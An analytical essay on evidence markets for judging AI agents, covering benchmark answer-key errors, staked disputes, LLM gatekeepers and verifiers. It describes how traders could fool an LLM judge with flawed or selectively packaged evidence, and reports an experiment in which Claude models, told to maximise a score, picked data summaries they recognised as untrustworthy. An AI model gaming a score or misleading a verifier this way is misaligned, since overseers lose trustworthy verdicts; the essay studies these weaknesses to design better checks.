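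With only two models, the score is 1 if exactly one of them solves the question and 0 otherwise, so traders have no reason to submit questions on which the models agree. If A can do 90% of the team's tasks and B can do 88%, there might be 5% that only A can do and 3% that only B can do. On a representative sample of these disputed tasks, A would solve 62.5% and B would solve 37.5%. A's lead grows from 2 points to 25, which makes the lottery more likely to pick the better model but would badly mislead a team that wants to know how much better A is.

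With more models, the score has a more serious problem, because it ignores which model succeeds. If only one of ten models solves a question, the score is 9, whichever model it is. A question that only the strongest model solves may reveal a real difference in ability. If only the weakest solves it, the question may test an odd piece of knowledge, or its answer key may be wrong, in which case nine models can answer correctly and be marked wrong while the tenth makes the same mistake as the key.

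Even if only a small proportion of keys are wrong, many of the best-paid questions can therefore have wrong keys. If 5% of candidate questions have a wrong key, and each of the ten models independently has a 10% chance of matching it, exactly one model matches the key on 39% of these questions. If exactly one model also solves 2% of the questions with correct keys, about half of all questions that score 9 have a wrong key.

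Questions with wrong answer keys are easy enough to find. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that errors in older datasets reappear in newer ones, sometimes across many generated variants. These errors also account for a large share of the questions that strong models appear to fail. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that several widely used tests had more faulty questions than the number of errors developers reported for leading models.

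Invalid benchmark questions can change how models rank. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems of which about 5% are invalid. Among the models tested, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on the original set and second from the top on the corrected set.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, is an example of choosing questions that models fail. Its developers tested every question on leading models and rejected those that a model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026). The research organisation FutureHouse later found that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's developers put the rate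 at 18% after their own review.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the whole exam. It accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Where the original question or answer was wrong, the correction raised the accuracy of eight leading models by an average of 30 to 40 percentage points. Selecting for failure is probably not the only cause of the errors, because the exam's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question. An evidence market would add a financial reason to submit flawed questions, so it would depend heavily on the gatekeeper to reject them.

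### Changing the score or the sample

A better score would take into account which models succeed. Truong and colleagues assume that a test measures one underlying ability. Models that do well overall should then do better on each valid question, so a question is worth reviewing if results on it correlate negatively with overall performance. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the questions that this kind of check flagged.

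For ten models whose overall scores are evenly spaced, the two measures give very different results:

| Models that solve the question | Discriminative score | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|---|
| The five strongest | 1 | 0.87 |
| Only the strongest | 9 | 0.52 |
| Only the weakest | 9 | −0.52 |

An operator could withhold payment for questions with a negative correlation until someone has checked them. It could not reject them automatically, because a model that is weak overall may be strong in one area. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that valid questions can have negative correlations when a test measures several abilities. Calculating the correlation also requires results from many models, so this method would not work in a market with two coding agents unless the operator ran other agents on the same questions.

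Neither score stops a trader from submitting 30 sound questions about large files. A cap on each participant's submissions would help, much as averaging over 60 seconds limited the effect of a single push on Polymarket. If nobody could supply more than 1% of the items, the trader in that example could submit only two, and A's lead would shrink to one point. To enforce the cap, the operator would again have to know which accounts belong to the same person.

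The operator could also fix the mix of questions in advance, for example 10% about large files and 20% about unfamiliar languages. This would stop traders from filling the market with one kind of task, though they could still search for favourable questions within each kind.

The team could remove the problem by using a random sample. After trading closes, it would draw 200 of last quarter's bug reports at random, run both agents on them and settle by the results. If only A can fix 15% of such bugs and only B can fix another 5%, A scores higher in more than 99% of samples. Nobody can influence the draw by searching, so the team can declare the higher-scoring agent the winner without a lottery. This amounts to external resolution, so honest forecasting is again exactly optimal.

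According to Gensyn's *What is Delphi?*, its test markets on Delphi used a simpler fixed rule, with a predetermined benchmark for each market. Published benchmarks can leak into training data, a problem fresh bug reports would largely avoid.

A team that has a record of its own work and can check 200 results should therefore prefer a random sample. Evidence markets make more sense when there is no such record, or when the people with relevant cases will share only a few of them. A litigator, for instance, may be able to release one anonymised contract clause but not a random selection of her clients' contracts.

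In those cases, the operator could pay for effort instead of results. It would assign a topic and pay a fixed fee for a question and a carefully checked answer, whichever model solved it. The contributor would have to submit the question before seeing how the models do on it, and the operator can enforce this rule only if it controls access to the models. If the models are public, contributors can test many questions in private and submit only those that suit them. A fixed fee also rewards quick, careless work, so the operator would have to spend part of its budget on expert rechecks of some answers.

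## Checking the evidence

An evidence market pays for whatever its gatekeeper admits, and all its guarantees assume that false, irrelevant and duplicate items earn nothing. If an outside event settles the bets, a gatekeeper's mistake wastes some of the sponsor's money and clutters the record. If the evidence settles the bets, a question with a fabricated answer can also change which agent wins, so whoever wrote it can earn money from both the evidence and a bet.

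Traders' bets would bias how they check evidence, so Hossain and colleagues have a language model check it instead and let traders stake money against the model's decisions.

### From first verdict to appeal

When bets settle by the submitted evidence, the procedure has five steps:

1. The gatekeeper, which can see all the evidence admitted so far, accepts or rejects a new item and gives its reasons.
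2. A dispute window opens for a limited time. Anyone who thinks the verdict is wrong can bid for the right to challenge it, and the bids are stakes.
3. The highest bidder wins. The auction is second-price, which normally means that the winner puts up only the second-highest bid.
4. The winner writes a counter-argument, and the same model decides again with the whole history in front of it.
5. If the model reverses its verdict, the challenger gets the stake back plus a small reward from trading fees. Otherwise the operator keeps the stake.

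Suppose the stake is 100 and the reward is 10. A challenger that succeeds with probability *p* expects to gain

10*p* − 100(1 − *p*),

which is positive only if *p* is above 100/110, or 91%. A trader who is 80% sure of winning expects to lose 12, and that is before counting the work of writing the argument.

A challenge is worthwhile at a lower chance of success for someone who gains from the reversal in another way. If the gatekeeper wrongly rejects evidence worth 6.93 to its contributor, the contributor should appeal when the chance of winning is above 86%. A trader with 1,000 shares of agent B has more to gain from removing a question that only agent A can answer. In a close race with 100 questions and a temperature of 0.1, replacing that question with a neutral one raises B's chance by about 2.5 percentage points, which is worth $25 to this trader. A challenge is then worthwhile if its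 chance of success is above 74%.

The auction favours such traders too. A neutral challenger with a 95% chance of winning the challenge can afford to stake up to 190 for a reward of 10. The holder of the 1,000 shares can afford to stake 198 with only an 85% chance, so the holder wins the auction with a weaker case. Hossain and colleagues want upper and lower limits on stakes to deter frivolous challenges and rich manipulators. But a lower limit of 100 also excludes every neutral challenger whose chance is below 91%.

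They argue that a trader who knows the model made a mistake can expect to profit from a challenge, but this depends on how often the model corrects itself when given a sound objection. If it does so 60% of the time, a neutral challenger who is certain the verdict is wrong still expects to lose 34, and would need a reward of 67 to break even.

However, a larger reward gives traders more reason to stage a dispute. A trader could submit evidence with a hidden flaw from one account, wait for the gatekeeper to accept it, then expose the flaw from another account and collect the reward. Submitting evidence is free under the proposed rules, but Hossain and colleagues mention in a footnote that the operator could require a stake. A stake larger than the reward would make this scheme unprofitable.

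### Staked disputes on Polymarket

Polymarket already settles many of its bets through staked disputes. It uses UMA, a blockchain protocol in which someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond. The proposal stands unless someone challenges it in time. If it is challenged, holders of the UMA token vote, and those with more tokens get more votes.

Few proposals reach a vote. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counts 2,358 disputed markets, less than 1% of those that UMA settled. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) found only 558 disputed events in Polymarket's records up to October 2025, but those events had $972 million in trading. A low dispute rate may mean that most proposals were right, but it may also mean that some wrong ones were not worth the cost of a challenge.

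A case from 2025 shows how the appeal itself can fail. In March, a Polymarket market with $7 million in bets on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States settled on "yes", although nobody had confirmed a deal. One holder reportedly cast 5 million tokens from three wallets, about a quarter of the votes, according to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market*. Polymarket refused refunds and said the case was not "a market failure", according to Protos' *Polymarket’s $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today*.

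The other market was on whether President Zelensky would wear a suit before July, and its trading volume exceeded $200 million. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Traders disputed both "yes" and "no", and the token holders decided on "no". UMA's co-founder denied any manipulation, and the dispute may have arisen just because the question was badly defined. An evidence market would face similar disputes over whether a contract clause is relevant or whether two test questions are duplicates.

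A language model holds no tokens or bets, so it doesn't have the conflict of interest found in the mineral-deal case. But UMA sends an appeal to different people from those who made the original proposal, while the evidence market sends it back to the model whose verdict is in dispute. That model may misread the item the same way again.

Wen and colleagues tested whether models could replace the token vote. They gave five models 259 disputed markets that UMA had since settled and told them to search only for information from before the ruling. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA in 90% of cases, Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 88% and the weakest model in 71%. These figures measure agreement with token holders, who may have been wrong. The models could barely predict from a market's rules whether it would be disputed. The best was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so an operator could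 not rely on them to identify likely disputes in advance.

### Paying for a change of belief

Hossain and colleagues propose a simpler check for bets that an outside event settles. The operator asks the gatekeeper for the probability of each outcome before and after it reads a new submission. The submission's quality is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the second forecast from the first, the same measure that appears in a trader's expected payment.

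A duplicate or irrelevant item should leave the forecast unchanged and earn nothing. Hossain and colleagues expect the model's general knowledge to protect it from false items too. That may work for false claims about well-known facts, but the model cannot use general knowledge to detect an invented record of what happened when someone ran a particular patch. A convincing invention would earn more the further it moved the gatekeeper's forecast. A move from 0.5 to 0.9 scores 0.37, and one from 0.9 to 0.1 scores 1.76.

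Even with honest evidence and a perfectly rational gatekeeper, the score depends on how a trader packages the items. Suppose one test result moves the gatekeeper's probability that agent A is better from 0.5 to 0.9, and another moves it back to 0.5. Submitted apart, they score 0.37 and 0.51. Submitted together, they leave the forecast at 0.5 and score nothing. For two results that both favour A, the effect runs the other way:

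| Gatekeeper's forecast | Quality if submitted apart | Quality if submitted together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 → 0.9 → 0.5 | 0.37 + 0.51 = 0.88 | 0 |
| 0.5 → 0.75 → 0.9 | 0.13 + 0.07 = 0.20 | 0.37 |

A trader therefore earns more by submitting conflicting results separately and agreeing results together. If β starts at 100 and falls by a tenth for each point of quality, the conflicting pair earns 6.13 at an even market price when submitted one result at a time. Ten such pairs would earn 41.9, well over half of the operator's maximum loss, without changing the gatekeeper's final judgement.

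Hossain and colleagues require that the order of a trader's submissions not matter, and they conclude that their market meets this requirement. They show that a trader earns the same whether it submits evidence and a forecast together or one after the other, provided the evidence has the same quality in both cases. The discriminative score satisfies this condition because it adds up a fixed score for each item. The belief-shift measure does not, because it can give the same two results a quality of either 0.88 or zero.

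The problem also undermines the stronger result that traders do best by submitting all their evidence. The proof requires that adding an item to a submission never lowers the submission's quality. A trader that visits once with the conflicting pair earns nothing if it submits both results, but 2.64 if it submits only one and keeps its forecast at 0.5. The team would then see evidence for one agent, even though the trader knows the evidence is balanced.

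Replacing the divergence with another measure of distance, which Hossain and colleagues allow, would not help. If bundling made no difference to the total score, two items that together return the forecast to its starting point would have to score zero in total. Either both would score zero, or one would score below zero and its contributor would have to pay for submitting it. An operator could score each item in a bundle separately, but a trader could still write up two findings as one item.

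### Trading while the gatekeeper decides

Checks take time, and a market that stopped for each one would be too slow to use. Hossain and colleagues let trading continue by charging each buyer the highest price that the results of pending checks could justify and refunding any excess later.

In the earlier market, β is 100 and the operator has sold 50 more shares of A than of B. Suppose β will fall to 50 if the gatekeeper accepts a pending item. Someone who buys 10 shares of A would pay $6.34 if the item is rejected and $7.50 if it is accepted, so the operator charges the higher price, $7.50. For 30 shares of B, the prices are $12.41 after a rejection and $9.99 after an acceptance, so the operator charges $12.41. In general, lowering β makes trades that push the price towards certainty more expensive and trades that push it back towards an even split cheaper.

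Each buyer pays once and, after any refund, has spent what the shares would have cost with an instant verdict. But the buyer still has to choose how many shares to buy without knowing the verdict. A trader who wants to bring A's price to 0.55 needs 30 shares of B if the gatekeeper rejects the item and 40 if the gatekeeper accepts it. The longer the verdict takes, the more trades depend on such guesses, and a dispute window of a day or two would add to the delay.

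### How often model judges are right

In the closest large test of models as gatekeepers, the models settled finished prediction markets. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) used 1,189 questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market whose staff decide the outcomes. The three models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and one that is listed as GPT-5 nano in the text but GPT-4o in the results tables. They received the same web sources, up to ten per question, and answered yes or no with a confidence between 0 and 1.

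| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Best single model (DeepSeek V3) | 82.4% |
| Majority vote | 82.9% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 83.4% |
| Vote after the models read one another's reasoning | 76.1% |

The weighted vote's lead over the best single model is 1.0 percentage point, or 12 questions. Kota calls the lead statistically significant, but the reported tests compare only the combined methods with one another. The 1,189 questions come from only 703 separate markets, so a 12-question lead could easily be chance. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, so by the formula given at the beginning, the three models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

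The paper's counts do not support Kota's explanation for the poor result after discussion, which is that confident models talked others out of correct answers. The models changed only 88 answers after reading each other's reasoning, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. These changes imply that the models were right only 75% to 76% of the time before any discussion, compared with 81% to 82% when they answered alone, so something other than the discussion must have differed between the two runs. Reading another model's argument was about as likely to spoil an answer as to correct it, which is a poor sign for an appeal in which the gatekeeper reconsiders after reading one side's case.

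Agreement between the models was more useful than discussion. They were right 88% of the time when all three independently gave the same answer, and 58% of the time when they split. On the 563 questions where they agreed and had high average confidence, they were right 97.9% of the time. An operator could accept such verdicts automatically and send the rest to people. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes this as one of several ways to tolerate errors. Kota chose the confidence cutoff using the same questions on which he measured accuracy, so accuracy on new questions might be somewhat lower.

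Even so, all three models were wrong on the same 114 or so questions. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode in a season of *Saturday Night Live*. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned it, and all three models took his absence from lists of hosts as proof that he had not. Newer models would probably reason better about such gaps, but they would still lack the missing information.

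Accuracy also varied by subject, from 93% on sports to 58% on questions about companies. A gatekeeper for an evidence market has a different task, so these percentages do not apply to it directly. Suppose, though, that it correctly judges 83% of sound items and 83% of flawed ones. If traders submit five flawed items for every sound one, about half of the admitted evidence is flawed. Traders have little reason to submit fewer flawed items if they are not charged for rejected ones.

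A small deposit would make it unprofitable to submit flawed items at random. If an admitted item earns 6.93, a trader who does this expects to earn 1.18 from each item. If the trader also loses a deposit of 1.50 whenever the gatekeeper rejects an item, that becomes a small expected loss. An honest contributor would still expect to earn 5.50. The deposit works only if traders cannot tell in advance which flawed items will pass.

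### When the contributor chooses what the verifier sees

*The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator* (Oikonomou and Raonic, 2026) tested a case where the person or program submitting evidence can tell. The verifier was a fixed program that decided whether any equation built from a list of candidate terms explained simulated data, such as the spread of a substance in a fluid. It could name an equation, report that the list lacked a necessary term, or give no verdict.

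The verifier received only a numerical summary of the data, which the agent could choose from twelve options. The summaries differed in how many moments in time they sampled (7, 13 or 25) and how many weighting curves they used to average the data. Every summary was a permitted calculation on unaltered data. But seven samples are too few to average a rapidly varying curve accurately, and the verifier can wrongly attribute the resulting numerical error to a missing term.

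A public score gave 10 points for a definite verdict, plus a bonus of up to 4 for declaring a term missing but only 1 for naming an equation. In one example, the summary with 7 samples and 5 curves led to a wrong verdict but scored 13.77, higher than the 10.87 for the summary with 25 samples and 2 curves, which led to the right equation.

Oikonomou and Raonic then chose the highest-scoring summary in 1,800 cases. The correct equation was available in 1,500 of them, and the verifier wrongly declared a term missing in all 1,500. The result was so extreme because the score was biased towards declaring terms missing. When they adjusted the score's constants afterwards, the best version still produced 13 errors in 180 cases.

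They also asked three Claude models to choose a summary, giving them different goals but the same information about each summary, including the verdict it would produce. The table shows the number of wrong verdicts in 180 cases where the correct equation was available:

| | Be accurate | Be decisive | Maximise the score | Report missing physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 13 | 174 | 179 |
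| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 13 | 144 | 180 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 14 | 102 | 180 |

The models could often recognise the bad summaries. In a separate prompt, Opus 4.8 named the summary with 7 samples and 5 curves as the least trustworthy in 188 of 216 cases. In those 188 cases, it chose that summary 175 times when told to report missing physics and twice when told to be accurate. These were single choices by models from one company, so they don't show how an agent would behave over a longer investigation.

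A trader in an evidence market would have the same kind of choice, and under the belief-shift measure would earn the most from the presentation that shifts the gatekeeper's belief furthest, even if another were more accurate. Checking that each number is correct would not catch a misleading presentation, because the numbers in the misleading summaries were also calculated correctly.

Oikonomou and Raonic compared two remedies on the 1,800 cases. A verifier that gave a verdict only when four related summaries agreed made 3 errors and left 362 cases undecided. One that always used the summary with 25 samples and 5 curves made 41 errors and left 317 undecided. On another 900 cases from PDEBench, a public collection of physics simulations, the fixed summary was right every time, while the agreement rule left 255 cases undecided. An operator can apply the simpler remedy, the fixed summary, by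 prescribing the form of evidence in advance, for example by requiring the results of a whole test suite instead of whichever tests the contributor picks.

### Gathering evidence without a market

If the gatekeeper can run checks itself, it may not need traders to bring evidence. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system without bets or payments that checks an agent's finished work and records the evidence for its verdict.

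The system divides the checking among six language-model roles. One breaks the agent's work into claims. Another lists the conditions the work must meet, and a critic looks for conditions that are missing or too strict. The other three propose a test for each condition, run it and review the result. An ordinary program then computes the verdict from the reviewed results by fixed rules, so no model can set the verdict directly. A crashed or missing check never counts in the work's favour.

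The role that lists the conditions for the final result sees the task but not the agent's account of what it did. A coding agent therefore cannot persuade the verifier that passing the supplied tests is enough when the task requires more. This protects against the selective presentation that misled the verifier in the equation experiment, because the agent under review does not choose the evidence.

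Sun and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks that agents carry out through typed commands. For each task, the system had to pick the best of five recorded attempts. On the 36 tasks where some attempts had succeeded and others failed, it picked a successful one 30 times. A verifier that used the same underlying model, but only read the transcripts and scored each attempt, did so 24 times. Over all 89 tasks, the system picked a successful attempt 80 times and the verifier 74 times.

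The comparison probably overstates the new system's advantage. A task counted as a success if any of the attempts tied for the top rank had passed, and a verifier with a few verdict levels produces ties more often than one with finely graded scores. Using the transcript reader's best published version, which runs on a different model, would also have narrowed the gap to about two tasks.

An agent that received the verifier's objections while it worked also solved more tasks:

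| | Tasks | Agent alone | Agent with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym (software vulnerabilities) | 50 | 37 | 45 |

The verifier made runs take about ten times as long. Sun and colleagues did not give the agent the same extra computation when it worked alone, so some of the gain may come from more time and more attempts.

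One case closely resembles judge C's crash on an empty file. A task asked for a fast program that finds a matrix's largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector. The agent's program passed the benchmark's tests. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one, with entries of very different sizes, for which rounding made the program's answer wrong. It saved the matrix, so anyone can run the program on it and see the failure.

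The system picked a failed attempt in six tasks. In two it relied on files that the agent had changed, in two it rejected the only good attempt because it read an instruction too literally, and in two it could not run the decisive check. For a team that reviews patches, this approach still looks like a more direct way to get evidence than a market, but it cannot supply the contract clause that only the litigator has seen.

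### Is checking easier than producing?

Hossain and colleagues justify using a model as the gatekeeper partly by arguing that checking a solution is easier than producing one, and they expect the remaining errors to shrink as models improve. Judge C's crash fits this argument, because it may take imagination to think of testing an empty file, but confirming the crash takes one run of the program.

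The argument is weaker for a test question with a disputed answer, because the gatekeeper may have to solve the question to know whether the answer is right. Expert reviewers passed many faulty answers in Humanity's Last Exam. Confirming that something never happened is also no easier than searching for it, as the Glen Powell case shows. Even when a program can test the work, the tenfold running time of Sun and colleagues' system suggests that thorough checking can take longer than the work itself.

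Unlike an ordinary author, a trader can also produce many flawed items and submit only one that the gatekeeper will miss, while the gatekeeper has to judge every item correctly.

### Committing to one model in advance

That advantage grows if traders know exactly which model will judge, but there is a good case for telling them. In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, the political economist Andrew Hall proposes that a market's creator fix the model version and the prompt at the start and record both on a blockchain. a16z crypto has invested in Gensyn, so it has a financial interest in such markets.

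Under this proposal, traders can inspect the AI judge before they bet, and nobody can change the rules afterwards. Hall accepts that the judge will make mistakes but argues that it only has to be predictable, since traders can then allow for its mistakes in the price. He also concedes that someone could manipulate the sources it relies on. In one market that depended on an online map of the war in Ukraine, someone allegedly edited the map to change the outcome.

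Predictable verdicts may be enough for people who only want to bet, but they are less useful to a sponsor who wants true evidence, and they help traders submit false evidence. If a flawed item has a 17% chance of passing and a trader can privately try 20 independent versions on the same model, the chance that at least one passes is 98%. The trader can then submit that version without risking its deposit, because it already knows the verdict. A challenger could test counter-arguments in the same way.

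The operator could fix a list of models in advance and draw one at random after each submission. This keeps the rules fixed while making the verdict harder to predict, but models share many weaknesses. In Kota's study, Llama was also wrong in 77% of the cases that DeepSeek got wrong.

Random human checks would give better protection, because a trader cannot use a model to practise passing them. Suppose an expert rechecks 5% of the admitted items after the gatekeeper's verdict, and a contributor whose item turns out to be flawed loses the payment and a deposit. For an item that earns $6.93, a deposit of about $132 makes it unprofitable to submit a flawed item, even one that is certain to pass the gatekeeper. If the expert rechecks 20%, about $28 is enough. A trader with a large bet on the result would have to put down a larger deposit. Honest contributors get their deposits back unless the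 expert makes a mistake, but a litigator may not want to tie up $132 for a payment of $7, so the operator would probably have to pay for the more frequent checks.
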